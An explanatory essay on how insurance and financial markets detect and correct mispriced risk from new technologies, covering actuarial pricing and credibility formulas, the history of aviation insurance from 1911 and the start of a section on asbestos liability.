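# How Fast Insurance and Financial Markets Correct Mispriced Risk from New Technologies

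## How insurers price a danger with no record, and what counts as a correction

An insurer takes a fixed payment, the premium, and promises in return to pay for a loss that may never happen. Insurers set most premiums based on past losses. A company that has covered houses in one city for forty years knows roughly how many burn each year and what a fire costs. But the first aircraft, nuclear reactors, computer networks and AI systems came with little or no record of the harm they could do, so the insurers who covered them had to guess at the risk, and so did the investors who bought shares in the companies that built them.

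A mispriced risk is one whose price does not match its expected cost. The price may be too low or too high, or there may be no price at all because a policy covers the danger by accident. Technologies have differed greatly in how long insurers and investors took to find such errors, what alerted them and how they responded, partly for reasons of arithmetic.

### What a premium contains

An insurer has to collect enough to pay claims, run its business and earn a return on the capital that it puts at risk. Actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance prices, express this as a balance of income against outgo, which Werner and Modlin, in *Basic Ratemaking*, treat as a key concept of their textbook. Handouts from a seminar of the Casualty Actuarial Society (2014), an American professional body, give it in one line:

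premium = losses + loss adjustment expenses + underwriting expenses + underwriting profit

"Losses" here means expected losses, the chance of a claim multiplied by its average size. Loss adjustment expenses are the costs of investigating and settling claims, including legal fees. Underwriting expenses are commissions, salaries and taxes. The profit has to include a margin for uncertainty, since the insurer may have the expected loss wrong. That margin can be thin for car insurance, but for a danger with no record it may be larger than the expected loss.

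Once the claims are in, the usual test of a price is the loss ratio, which is losses divided by premiums. Across US property and casualty insurance in 2025 it was 66.5%, counting the cost of settling claims, according to the NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), a report from the association of American state insurance regulators. Other expenses took another 25.8%. The combined ratio, which also includes the dividends some insurers pay to policyholders, was 92.9%, so insurers kept about 7% of premiums as underwriting profit. The combined ratio was above 100% in four of the previous nine years, but the industry still made money in every one of them because insurers invest premiums until claims fall due.

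An insurer can use the same calculation to set a price. If expenses take 26% of premium and the insurer wants 4% for profit and uncertainty, up to 70% is left for losses. This 70% is the permissible loss ratio, so a customer with an expected loss of $700 should pay $700 ÷ 0.70 = $1,000.

The wording of a policy affects its cost as much as the premium does. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion removes a named cause of loss, such as war, from the coverage. Many policies use wording that is older than the technology that later causes a loss and neither includes nor excludes it, so the insurer may have to pay for a danger it never considered. Insurers call this silent coverage. Under affirmative coverage, the policy names the new danger and the insurer charges for it.

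Under an occurrence policy, the insurer pays for harm that happens during the policy's term, however many years later the claim arrives. Under a claims-made policy, it pays only for claims brought during the term. The two are almost the same for an air crash but very different for a disease that appears decades after someone breathed in a dust. Latency is the delay between exposure to a danger and the harm or claim that reveals it.

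Most insurers pass on or share part of a very large risk. They buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or join an insurance pool, a group whose members share every policy on a risk too large for any one of them. For the most extreme losses, a government may offer a backstop, a promise to pay whatever exceeds the amount private insurers will cover.

### Weighing a short record against a first guess

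Underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and at what price, set prices without waiting for statistics. *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* (Longley-Cook, 1962) quotes the American actuary Arthur Bailey on what happens when a new form of insurance begins. Opinions about the rate differ, but a consensus forms, and the resulting figure "soon becomes embedded in the minds of the underwriters as the 'right' rate". By the time loss figures arrive, underwriters no longer ask what the rate should have been, only how far to move the existing one.

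Actuaries have a formula for how far to move it:

price = Z × experience + (1 − Z) × prior estimate

Z is the credibility of the insurer's own loss record, a weight between 0 and 1. The formula gives the expected-loss part of the price, and expenses and profit are added to it. *Credibility* (Mahler and Dean, 2001) gives the example of carpenters whose employers pay $10 per $100 of payroll to insure them against injury at work, when a rate based on recent claims would be $5. With Z at 0.25, the new rate is $8.75. The method dates from the 1910s, when American states began to make employers buy this insurance and there were hardly any data for pricing it. A committee under Albert Whitney proposed the formula in 1918, according to *Bayes' Gift*, Goldman's history of the idea.

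In Whitney's version, Z = N / (N + K), where N is the number of observations and K is a constant. The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, showed that this is the best weighting of its kind whatever statistical distribution the losses follow. K is the variance that chance alone produces in a single observation, divided by the variance among the true rates that the insurer thinks possible. Z is small when the record is short. It is also small when claims vary greatly in size, because a few claims then give a poor estimate of the average. In figures that Longley-Cook reproduces, factories need thirty times as much fire premium as dwellings before their record deserves full weight. Finally, Z is small when the insurer is confident of its first guess, because it thinks only a narrow range of rates possible, which makes K large. An insurer that is confident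 but wrong will therefore learn slowly even if it applies the formula correctly.

American insurers have often used a cruder rule. They give a record full credibility, Z = 1, once it contains 1,082 claims, the number at which the observed frequency has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true one. If a record has fewer claims, n, then Z = √(n/1,082).

An insurer with no claims to go on has only its prior estimate. Longley-Cook faced this in the 1950s as chief actuary of the Insurance Company of North America, when his chief executive asked how likely two airliners were to collide in mid-air, which had never happened. Using data on other airline accidents, he answered in January 1955 that the company might reasonably expect anything from zero to four collisions in ten years, and that reinsurance seemed essential. Goldman records a collision two years later and another four years after that.

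### Aircraft, reactors and a slow disease

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 aircraft worth $10,000 each and believes that 5% of them will crash in a year. With a permissible loss ratio of 70%, it charges each owner $714. The true rate is 10%, so the insurer gets about 100 crashes instead of the 50 it expected and pays out $1 million against $714,000 of premium, a loss ratio of 140%. That is too many crashes to be bad luck, because at a true rate of 5% the count would rarely differ from 50 by more than 14. Mahler and Dean calculate that 96 claims are enough to put the observed frequency within 20% of the true one with 95% probability, so the insurer can use a single year's crashes to place the rate somewhere between 8% and 12%.

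Correcting a price can take longer than detecting the error. An insurer that applied the 1,082-claim rule mechanically would give 100 crashes a Z of 0.30 and raise its rate from 5% to 6.5%. If it weighed each later year in the same way, about half of the error would remain after two years. Longley-Cook wrote that the customary Z is probably too small for a class of insurance unrelated to any other, because the old rate rests on as little data as the new record. He also noted that insurers often capped changes in individual rates at 25% per revision, unless the overall figures showed a major shift. Under that cap, a rate that ought to double needs four revisions.

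Now take 100 nuclear reactors with an accident rate of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. Nobody knows which. Ten years pass without an accident. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of so clean a record is 37%; if it is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 90%. The record favours the lower rate, but it would be no surprise under the higher one. To rule out 1 in 1,000 at the 95% level takes about 3,000 reactor-years without an accident, which for these 100 reactors means thirty years. (The actuaries who drew up a rating plan for American nuclear plants in 1972 faced this problem in earnest.)

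One insurer has 1,000 aircraft-years of experience and the other has 1,000 reactor-years. If the aircraft insurer initially thought 5% and 10% equally likely, its K would be about 110 and it could give its record a Z of 0.90. If the reactor insurer initially thought its two rates equally likely, its K would be about 2,700 and its Z would be 0.27. After a decade without an accident, its estimate would fall from 5.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years to 4.0. An accident would shift the insurer's opinion about which rate is right more than the quiet decade does, because exactly one accident is four times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower, while no accident is about two and a half times as probable under the lower rate as under the higher. The insurer also gets experience of what an accident costs only when one happens.

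A slow disease is worse for the insurer than either. Imagine a material that injures 1,000 workers a year, with claims that arrive 30 years after exposure. The injuries are frequent enough for reliable statistics, but N stays at zero for 30 years. By then, an insurer that sells an occurrence policy each year will have sold 30 at the wrong price and will owe money for some 30,000 injuries. It can raise next year's premium but cannot charge more for the old policies. Under claims-made policies the insurer would know just as little for those 30 years, but it could change its price as soon as claims began. Any earlier correction would have to come from revising the prior estimate with evidence from doctors or factory inspectors, which an insurer has to seek out.

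These calculations all assume, as Bühlmann's did, that losses happen independently of one another. But a storm or a computer virus can strike 10,000 policyholders at once. Such correlated losses undo the main benefit of insurance, because spreading a risk among many people does not help when they all claim on the same day. Correlation also reduces how much an insurer can learn from its record. If the losses of n policies have a correlation of ρ with one another, the insurer learns about as much from them as from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent policies. For 10,000 policies and a modest ρ of 0.1, that is ten. As ρ approaches 1, it falls to one, however many policies there are. Bühlmann also assumed that each risk stays the same from year to year, and said in 1965 that actuaries ought to work next on risks that follow a trend. A technology that its makers redesign every few years breaks this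 assumption, because some of the old record describes machines that nobody uses any more.

### Why competition may leave an error in place

Competition among insurers corrects prices that are too high, because any insurer with a better estimate can undercut the rest and take their customers. It works less well when prices are too low.

Suppose a customer's true expected loss is $100,000, and five insurers independently estimate it at $80,000, $90,000, $100,000, $110,000 and $120,000. On average they are exactly right, but the customer buys from the cheapest, which is the insurer that underestimated the danger most. Economists call this the winner's curse. Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) discusses it as one of a series of anomalies, findings that are hard to explain if people choose rationally. A careful bidder would add something to every quote to allow for it, because winning is evidence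 of having guessed low. The allowance should be larger when estimates differ more, and they differ most when there is no loss record to base them on. An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it on a stock exchange and push the price down, but an insurer who thinks a rival's premium is too low can do little to push it up and loses the customer.

It is unclear how much mispricing the winner's curse causes. A report on the subject by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the British professional body, lists the Australian public liability crisis as an example. But Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, tested the idea on American general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims by outsiders, and their results favoured another cause. For 1980 to 1982, they compared how fast each insurer's premiums grew with how far it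 later had to raise its forecast of losses. If the winner's curse were at work, inexperienced insurers should have grown fast and then found their forecasts too low, but in general they did not. The pattern did appear among insurers that passed a lot of their liabilities to reinsurers, and it was weaker among mutuals, which their policyholders own. Harrington and Danzon concluded that the price-cutters were firms with little to lose from bankruptcy. They could sell cheaply, collect premiums at once and face the claims years later, while state guarantee funds reassured their customers. Sounder rivals then had reason to cut prices too, to keep business that would be profitable in later years.

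General liability was an old line of business with plenty of shared data. Opinions would differ more about a new technology, which limits what the test can settle there. Harrington and Danzon also note that when rivals match each other's cuts, comparisons between firms are less able to detect either cause. *Crises in Medical Malpractice Insurance*, a later work by Harrington and co-authors on American malpractice cover, describes earlier findings of excessive price-cutting by some general liability insurers in both the early 1980s and the mid-to-late 1990s, and leaves both explanations open. Under either one, well-informed insurers can knowingly charge too low a price, so the choice between them matters less for the speed of correction than it might seem.

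Insurance prices also rise and fall with the supply of capital. An insurer needs capital in rough proportion to the cover it sells, and a large loss uses some of it up. Raising new capital from outside costs more than keeping profits; *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows* quotes the economist Ralph Winter (1994) on the cost of the "round-trip", in which a company pays earnings out to shareholders and then issues new shares to get the same money back. So after a bad year insurers rebuild their capital slowly out of profits, and cover is scarce and expensive, which the trade calls a hard market. Once capital is plentiful again, prices fall, sometimes below cost, and the market is soft. This swing is called the underwriting cycle.

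The general liability figures that Harrington and Danzon assembled show one underwriting cycle. On later estimates of the losses, margins shrank every year from 1979 to 1984 and were negative in 1983 and 1984, and premiums then rose sharply in 1985 and 1986. Changes in interest rates account for part of the movement, because an insurer that earns more on its investments can charge less. Among the studies they review, Cummins and Outreville (1987) found a pattern in insurers' results consistent with a cycle, while Gron (1992) found little sign that changes in capital drive prices in soft markets. The theory that changes in capital drive prices explains why cover becomes expensive after a disaster better than it explains why cover becomes too cheap beforehand.

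A jump in premiums after a disaster is therefore poor evidence that insurers have learned what the danger costs, since they may only be short of capital. The same doubt applies to cyber insurance, where prices rose after a wave of ransomware attacks and later fell.

American insurers held a record $1.27 trillion of capital at the end of 2025, according to the NAIC. Commercial premiums rose by 1.9% on average in the last quarter, compared with 5.4% a year earlier. Commercial property premiums were falling, but liability premiums stayed firm because lawsuits were growing more expensive. The reinsurance market was also softening in August 2026, when the rating agency AM Best asked whether reinsurers could resist competing on price, as Howard (2026) reported in *Can Reinsurers Maintain Underwriting Discipline or Will 'Irrational' Competition Return?*. The agency recalled that investors founded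 new reinsurers after the hurricanes of 2005, when people in the market wondered whether better catastrophe models and new kinds of capital would reduce the swings in prices. Many reinsurers gave up pricing discipline to compete. In a market like this, an insurer that excludes an uncertain new danger, or charges for it, risks losing the customer to one that covers it at no extra charge.

### Four forms of correction and four dates

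Insurers who decide they have mispriced a risk can respond in four ways. They can change the price. They can change the terms, by adding an exclusion, lowering the limit or moving from occurrence to claims-made policies. They can stop selling the cover. Or they can reduce the danger, by inspecting the customer's premises, refusing customers who lack some safety device, or giving a discount to those who have it. Scholars call the last response regulation by insurance. It can work through the price and the terms, so one change may fall into more than one of these categories.

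All four count as corrections here, since each brings what the insurer charges closer to what it expects to pay, but they affect victims and policyholders very differently. After a price rise, victims still have an insurer to pay them, and the policyholder has a reason to be careful if safer conduct earns a lower premium. An exclusion protects the insurer but does not itself reduce the danger. The policyholder now bears the cost, which may make it more careful, unless it is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the damages a court might order. In that case victims go uncompensated and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter carelessness.

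Four dates measure the speed of correction in each case:

1. the first credible warning, meaning evidence on which an attentive insurer could have acted;
2. the first large loss;
3. the first change in price or terms;
4. the first run of years in which premiums cover losses.

The time between the warning and the change in price or terms shows how long the market took to respond. If the change comes only after the large loss, insurers probably needed the loss to convince them, though they have sometimes excluded a danger before it cost them much. The time between the change and the run of adequate years shows how long they then took to get the price right. For the 1,000 aircraft, the whole sequence could take a few years. For the slow disease, the warning might come decades before the loss. For the reactors, there might be no large loss at all, and then nobody could be sure that the price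 was ever wrong.

The date of a credible warning needs care because hindsight makes warnings look more credible than they did to people who were hearing many others at the time. So does the date set by a run of adequate years, because years that looked adequate can prove inadequate when old policies produce new claims. At the end of 1989, American insurers had still not paid 11.8% of the general liability losses they reported for accidents in 1980.

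## Aviation from 1911: frequent, visible losses and a quarter-century of judgment

Early aviation was the new technology most like the imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft. Crashes were common and public, and an insurer soon knew what a wrecked aircraft had cost, so insurers should have learned to price this danger quickly if they can do so for any new technology. They stopped selling quickly when they lost money, but they took until about 1933, some 22 years after the first policy, to collect enough in premiums to cover damage to the aircraft themselves. At the end of 1937 they were still paying out more for airline passengers than they took in.

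### Out in 1912 and out again in 1921

The first aviation policy came from Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of underwriters share risks. Lloyd's dates it to 1911. A history from the insurance publisher IRMI gives 1912, and *Premium Influence (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2007) gives 1913, following an account from 1920. The underwriters adapted the wording of marine policies, which is why aviation insurers still call the aircraft the hull. They knew flying was dangerous. In 1908 a propeller broke on an aeroplane flown by Orville Wright, and his passenger became the first person to die in an aeroplane accident. In 1912, after bad weather caused a series of crashes, Lloyd's underwriters stopped selling aviation policies.

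Insurers tried again in 1919. In Britain, Cuthbert Heath, the underwriter who had written Lloyd's first burglary and earthquake policies, started the British Aviation Insurance Association. About 90 companies set up a Scandinavian pool before the region had an airline. In the United States, the Home, Fireman's Fund, Aetna Life and others formed the National Aircraft Underwriters Association. Sweeney recounts its history in *Aircraft Insurance*, a paper he read to the Casualty Actuarial Society in 1928. Some loss ratios reached 200%, the members lost interest, and the association had practically disbanded by the end of 1921.

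American aviation underwriters later took 60% as their permissible loss ratio. By that standard, a ratio of 200% means the premium was less than a third of what it should have been. Insurers could have tripled it, but few customers could have paid. Governments had sold their wartime training aircraft cheaply, and young pilots toured the country in them giving exhibitions and short rides, few of them at a profit.

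Heath closed his association in 1921 too, because, in words quoted by Lloyd's, "there seems to be no immediate future in aviation insurance". His complaint was a lack of customers, so the British withdrawal is poor evidence that anybody had learned what flying cost to insure. American insurers, by contrast, withdrew because their prices had been far too low. Heath's association started up again in 1930.

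### Travelers buys some experience

Travelers, an insurer in Connecticut, was the only American company to keep selling aviation insurance through what Sweeney called the "lean years". It sold liability insurance but did not cover damage to the aircraft. Its executive Walter Cowles explained the prices in *Aircraft Insurance* in 1919. The basic charge was $125 a year for each aircraft, of which $50 covered injuries to people on the ground and $75 covered damage to their property. Owners who did stunts or gave lessons paid 60% more. Cowles knew of no actuarial reason for either figure and called them "a pure matter of conjecture". Insurance against liability to passengers was not available.

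Travelers had better data for pricing the insurance that employers had to buy for their pilots, because the War Department let the company's actuaries see the records of wartime training, in which 298 people had died in 869,831 flying hours. The actuaries excluded deaths from stunt flying and half of those from collisions, since private pilots would not be using crowded training fields. That left 23 deaths per 100,000 hours. They assumed that a civilian pilot would fly 400 hours a year, twice what the records suggested for an army pilot, which made the chance of death 9.2% a year. They also doubled the recorded injury rate because they suspected that field commanders had not reported minor injuries.

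The underwriters then halved their estimate of the share of dead pilots who would leave a family to support. Cowles admitted that they had hardly any data for this and did it "almost from necessity", to get a rate that would not be prohibitive. So even the best-documented price in early aviation was partly set by what customers could afford. Nine years later, Sweeney found insurers still using the 1919 rates because they had seen too few claims to justify a change. The underwriters who had made those rates said they had consistently lost money on them. Most would sell the cover only to customers who also bought something more profitable.

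Cowles had expected to lose money at first. He recommended the early "purchase" of experience and said that he had chosen the word advisedly.

### Pilot, aircraft, engine and territory

With so little data, underwriters judged each application separately. They looked mainly at the pilot, the aircraft, the engine and the territory, and most considered the pilot the most important. Estimates of the share of accidents that pilots caused ranged from 30% to 60%. Sweeney thought half was a safe figure, though he doubted that accidents had single causes. For example, if an engine stops at 2,000 feet and the pilot then fails to reach a field within gliding distance, the accident could be blamed on either.

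In 1919 underwriters had little information about a pilot beyond name and reputation. Cowles complained that there was no effective legal control over who could fly, and that existing licences were of no use to an insurer. Some underwriters set their own standards, such as 40 hours of solo flying. By 1928 the Department of Commerce was testing and classifying pilots. A private pilot needed 10 hours of solo flying before taking the test, an industrial pilot 50, and a commercial or transport pilot 200. The department also examined and licensed aircraft engaged in interstate commerce. Other aircraft needed only an identification number, which could mislead passengers because it looked official.

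Underwriters usually preferred air-cooled engines because the plumbing in water-cooled ones often failed. They also wrote off a water-cooled engine after 700 or 800 flying hours, compared with as many as 1,500 for an air-cooled one, although nobody knew how long either would last. Territory had lost much of its importance. Many policies from 1919 to 1921 required an aircraft to stay within gliding distance of its airfield, which cross-country flying had made impossible.

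Federal licences gave insurers classes to price by, though this took some years. Under the advisory rates of 1938, a private owner paid $30 per passenger seat for $5,000 of liability cover if the pilot had more than 250 hours of flying, $50 if the pilot had 100 to 250 hours, and $60 if the pilot had fewer than 100. Pilots with only a student or amateur licence could not carry passengers. The government's accident reports also gave insurers a denominator for calculating accident rates and a list of causes that no single company could have assembled.

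But underwriters still judged licensed pilots case by case. In 1928 they turned down some holders of the highest licence, and might accept a man on a three-engined Fokker but not on a three-engined Ford. Ten years later, unlike car insurers, they still approved every pilot individually. Their judgment of machines could be just as uncertain. Sweeney described a new 20-seat aircraft, worth $80,000, that was insured at five o'clock on a Monday and burned at four the next afternoon.

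### The price war of 1928

Insurers returned to aviation when there was business to win. In 1926, as new companies formed to compete for airmail contracts, the Independence Companies of Philadelphia began to sell hull and liability cover together. They had a near-monopoly and were rumoured to pass 80% to 90% of each risk to Lloyd's. Two more groups entered in 1928, and Travelers began to cover liability to passengers that spring. Aviation shares also boomed that year, and Sweeney thought much of the boom rested on sound logic.

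Passenger liability cover had initially cost about 3% of the policy limit, or $3,000 for $100,000 of cover. Competition soon halved that rate for some customers. Sweeney called it the least charted aviation cover and knew of no passenger's claim that had yet come to trial. Some operators feared that the courts would treat them like keepers of wild animals, who are liable even when they are not at fault. Insurers had therefore halved the price for some customers before they could estimate the cost of claims from either the accident record or the law.

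Insurers' losses on hulls appeared quickly. Comstock's 1933 paper *Aviation Casualty Insurance* gives the totals that insurers reported to New York's insurance department. Aviation premiums grew from $29,826 in 1926 to $4.0 million in 1929. Hull claims paid were 43% of premiums written in 1929, 102% in 1930 and 101% in 1931. For crash cover alone, the 1931 figure was 133%. (Comparing claims paid with premiums written gives only a rough loss ratio, but hull claims settle quickly enough to make it a fair guide.) By 1931 three pools, each of more than 30 companies, wrote most of the business. Brokers took each risk from pool to pool seeking a lower quote, and every pool cut its prices to keep its renewals.

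The correction came when insurers agreed to stop undercutting one another. In June 1932, at the New York department's request, the three pools formed the Board of Aviation Underwriters. Its rating committee met every morning to set a minimum price for each risk, and no member would quote below it. Comstock called it a gentlemen's agreement and predicted a slight improvement in results for 1932 and a marked one for 1933. Hull loss ratios were 72% on policies written in 1932 and 40% on those written in 1933.

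### Woodward's figures for 1932 to 1937

These ratios come from *Aviation Insurance*, which Woodward wrote for the Casualty Actuarial Society in 1938. The United States then had 9,152 licensed aircraft, of which scheduled airlines operated 386. Aircraft values ranged from under $1,000 to $750,000. If the pilot had more than 500 hours of flying time, crash insurance cost 12% of the aircraft's value each year for a careful private owner and 18% for a flying school. The owner still bore the first 10% of any loss.

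Woodward assumed a permissible loss ratio of 60%. Over six years, the loss ratio was 43% for the scheduled airlines' hull insurance and 102% for their passenger liability insurance. The table gives both by policy year, the year in which a policy began. The last column, from Mills's reply to Woodward in *Abstract of the Discussion of Papers Read at the Previous Meeting*, shows how dangerous airlines were in each calendar year.

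| Year | Airline hull loss ratio | Airline passenger liability loss ratio | Airline deaths per 100 million occupant miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 72% | 100% | 15.0 |
| 1933 | 37% | 33% | 4.6 |
| 1934 | 45% | 179% | 9.0 |
| 1935 | 19% | 91% | 4.8 |
| 1936 | 76% | 117% | 10.1 |
| 1937 | 10% | 99% | 8.4 |
| Six years | 43% | 102% | |

The hull price was somewhat high, since 72% of it would have been enough, but the passenger price needed to be 70% higher. Both covers insured the same flights, so misjudging how often airliners crashed cannot explain why only the passenger price was too low.

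What differed was how much a crash cost. Insurer and owner agreed the value of an aircraft in advance, so the most that the insurer could lose was known, and the premium rose in proportion to it. Nobody could agree the value of a passenger's life in advance. It depended on lawsuits, and Comstock warned that unsettled suits tend to grow and that an early profit often disappears once they are over. The death rate was almost the same in 1933 and 1935, but the loss ratio was 33% in one year and 91% in the other. (Policy years straddle calendar years, so the columns do not line up exactly.)

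Passenger losses were also correlated, since an accident bad enough to kill one passenger would probably kill them all. Insurers commonly sold cover of $10,000 to $20,000 per seat, so the loss of a full 21-seat Douglas DC-3 could cost $420,000 at the higher figure. The airlines in Woodward's record paid $690,022 for passenger liability in 1936. Insurers were losing money on passengers even though families still had to prove negligence. In 1937 a federal court in Wyoming dismissed a claim against United Air Lines because a crash was not enough to prove it.

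The 1928 price cuts probably contributed to the losses. Doubling the premium would have reduced the loss ratio from 102% to 51%, within the permissible ratio, although airlines by then paid by the passenger mile, so the old and new rates are not directly comparable. By 1938 the underwriters had been gradually raising passenger rates, and one of the three pools had stopped insuring scheduled airlines.

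They may have been in no hurry because other covers made up much of the loss. A customer could not buy passenger liability without also buying cover for people on the ground, and on that the airlines' loss ratio was only 12%. Adding up everything that airlines bought in Woodward's figures gives a loss ratio of 67%, not far above the target. For all aviation insurance it was 54%. The insurers as a body had a price that worked, made up of parts that were badly wrong in opposite directions. (The fire companies in a pool took the hull business and the casualty companies the liability, so the gain did not always go to the company that had borne the loss.)

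### Why she still thought it too early for actuaries

Neither Woodward nor the underwriters used these figures to calculate a rate; the underwriters treated them as a guide. Her two main reasons were that aircraft were few and differed widely in value and use, and that their design and operation were changing too fast for anyone to keep up.

Scheduled airlines had 50 accidents in 1937. Under the 1,082-claim rule, if every one had led to a claim, that year's record would deserve a Z of about 0.21, and six such years about 0.53. But six years was long enough for the fleet to change. By Mills's figures, the number of airliners fell from 564 in 1932 to 386 in 1937 while passenger miles rose from 127 million to 477 million, so the average airliner flew more than five times as many passenger miles. Much of the old record came from smaller aircraft that airlines were retiring.

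Private flying had more accidents, with 1,075 in the second half of 1937 if all flying outside the scheduled airlines is counted. That would have been enough to rate a single class, but insurers had to divide the accidents they covered by use, pilot and type of cover. Passenger liability outside the airlines had a respectable loss ratio of 54% overall, but the ratio was 3% for companies that flew their own executives and 122% for flying services, which carried passengers for hire and gave lessons.

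Woodward's treatment of personal accident insurance shows that an accurate death rate for passengers in general could still be a poor basis for setting premiums. By her estimate, about 600,000 people flew on scheduled airlines in 1937 and 51 died, or one in 11,765. At that rate, $1,000 of cover for a year should cost about nine cents in expected claims. Insurers charged $1.80, yet over three years their personal accident policies, including those for unscheduled flying, had a loss ratio of 103%. Woodward thought too few people were buying to spread the risk. The buyers may also have been the passengers who flew most, in which case the average death rate would have understated their risk.

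### How quickly did insurers learn?

Aviation's four dates are:

1. First credible warning: 1908, the first death in an aeroplane accident, before any insurer had sold a policy.
2. First large loss: 1912, the crashes that followed the first policies.
3. First change in price or terms: 1912, when Lloyd's underwriters withdrew.
4. First run of years in which premiums covered losses: 1933 to 1937 for hulls, when loss ratios averaged 38%. Airline passenger liability had no such run by the end of 1937.

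The first three dates fit the common idea that insurers learn quickly when losses are frequent and visible. A year after the first policy, they had seen enough to stop selling cover. But it takes much less information to know that a price is too low than to know what it should be, and an insurer that withdraws gets no more claims to learn from. Travelers did not withdraw, but the lessons it drew from early claims were not always good ones. After a few months of claims, Cowles thought that $50 was too little to charge for cover against injuries to people on the ground. By 1928 the price was above $100 for the same limits. By 1938 it was back to $50 for a private owner and at most $85 for a flying school, and the loss ratio for that cover, across all classes, was 9%. Either the first claims had misled the insurers, or they were holding a reserve in case an aircraft fell on a crowd, an accident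 that might easily not appear in six years of records.

It is also hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from learning. Airlines' death rate per occupant mile fell from 28.6 in 1930 to 4.5 in 1938, and the rate for other flying halved, so a price that was too low in 1930 could have become adequate without changing. This may have happened with fire insurance. Sweeney reported rates of 2.5% to 4.5% of an aircraft's value in 1928, and ten years later private owners paid an average of 3% for much the same cover. Fire claims paid were 102% of premiums in 1930, but the loss ratio on policies from 1932 to 1937 was 35%. The pools may have charged less in between, when they were undercutting one another, so the Board's minimum prices could account for part of the gain. Better aircraft, steadier pilots and the agreement between competitors all arrived within a few years, and the figures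 do not show how much each contributed. Mills credited insurers with some of the improvement in safety, which bears on the wider question of whether insurance makes technologies safer.

The hull record suggests that a price can be right without being set by competition. Competing insurers had cut hull prices until claims used up the whole premium. Prices recovered after a regulator asked the insurers to stop competing on price.

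### Airline insurance since then

Insurers now have a century of accident records, and they still often charge airlines too little. *The Aviation and Space Insurance Market* (Harding, Hart and colleagues, 2000), a report by a working party of British actuaries, found that airline premiums had averaged $1.2 billion a year since 1990 and claims $1.7 billion. Accident rates in industrial countries had fallen by 80% between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, but the working party found little correlation between premium rates and claims. A model from the reinsurer Swiss Re had predicted that between 1995 and 1998 liability rates would fall by 28% and hull rates by 35%, but they fell by 57% and 68%. Insurers were accepting unprofitable business to keep their market share until prices rose, and relying on reinsurance while they waited.

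Insurers could reprice a single customer much more quickly. After a Swissair crash in 1998, the group of about 40 airlines with which Swissair bought its insurance faced premium increases of 75% to 100% while other airlines were getting reductions, and the group broke up.

Claims exceeded premiums again in 2025, when major airline losses topped $1 billion, according to the broker Gallagher's *Airline Insurance Market Update Q1 2026* (2026). Underwriters at an airline industry meeting in March 2026 said that accidents were not generally becoming more common but that claims cost more to settle, according to IATA's *Risk & Insurance Management (RIM) Forum* (2026). Passenger liability had the same problem in the 1930s.

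The largest passenger disaster of 2025 was the Air India crash at Ahmedabad in June. Fortune (2025) reported that the head of one of the airline's insurers put the claim at about $125 million for the aircraft and $350 million for liability. Air India then renewed its insurance for about $33 million, up from $30 million the year before, according to London market sources quoted by Asia Insurance Post. At that price, the airline's premiums would take about 14 years to cover the expected cost of the crash. Insurers spread such losses over many airlines, so a small increase for one of them does not prove that its price is wrong. But increases for other airlines were also modest. AirInsight's *Aviation's Two-Speed Risk Market* reports that the broker WTW saw increases of about 10% for airlines with clean records in the second quarter of 2026. Some insurers wanted larger increases, but Gallagher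 found that too much capital was competing for the business.

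## Asbestos from 1918: a known danger that liability insurers did not price

Aviation insurers usually heard about a loss within days, while the insurers of companies that made and sold asbestos heard about theirs decades later. Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that does not burn, and manufacturers put it in pipe insulation, wallboard, floor tiles and brake linings. People who breathe in the dust can develop asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen). Symptoms can take 30 years or more to appear.

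Asbestos therefore comes close to the imaginary slow disease described earlier, except that insurers had a warning. By 1918 American life insurers were turning asbestos workers away, but liability insurers did not generally exclude asbestos from their American policies until the mid-1980s. The rating agency AM Best estimated in December 2025 that the claims will eventually cost American insurers about $100 billion (*Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*).

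### Thirteen deaths and a refusal

Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the life insurer Prudential, published the warning in a report on dusty trades for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1918). He wrote that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined asbestos workers because of the "assumed" unhealthiness of the industry. The word "assumed" was accurate, since Prudential recorded only 13 deaths of asbestos workers between 1907 and 1914, three of them from tuberculosis of the lungs. Hoffman thought these too few for definite conclusions, and the 1,082-claim rule would give them a credibility weight (Z) of about 0.11.

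Insurers did have experience of similar trades. In England and Wales, men aged 55 to 64 who worked with mineral dust, such as potters and plasterers, died of tuberculosis at 1.8 times the rate for all working men, and of other lung diseases at almost twice the rate. There was also one alarming report about asbestos itself. Edgar Collis, a British factory inspector, had found that five people with phthisis, a wasting lung disease, had died in five years at a weaving works with fewer than 40 staff. That is at least 25 deaths per 1,000 workers a year, about eight times the highest tuberculosis death rate in any age group of working men. Collis had gone to that factory because of a tip from the registrar-general, so it was not a fair sample. Hoffman still called the harmfulness of the dust self-evident and asked for an urgent medical investigation.

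Life insurers could act on evidence this thin because refusing asbestos workers cost them almost nothing. They asked each applicant's occupation, and there were few asbestos workers to lose as customers. They also did not need to know who might be at fault for a death, since life insurers pay whatever the cause.

In 1922 Louis Dublin, a statistician at another life insurer, Metropolitan Life, wrote that asbestos workers risked scarring of the lungs. This is recorded in *What They Knew, When They Knew it* (Morris, 1994), a chronology drawn from medical literature and company documents. *MetLife and its corporate allies* (2013), a study of company papers that came out in lawsuits, argues that the public learned about the dangers of asbestos and silica long after the industry did, and that Metropolitan Life's own interests largely explain the delay.

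### What Johns-Manville's doctor told the underwriters

In April 1957 the Home Office Life Underwriters Association (1957) devoted a morning to dangerous occupations. One panel discussed reducing or dropping the extra premiums that people in such jobs paid. An underwriter reported on nuclear energy, then introduced Kenneth Smith, a guest he had worked with closely. Smith was medical director of Johns-Manville, the largest supplier of asbestos in the United States.

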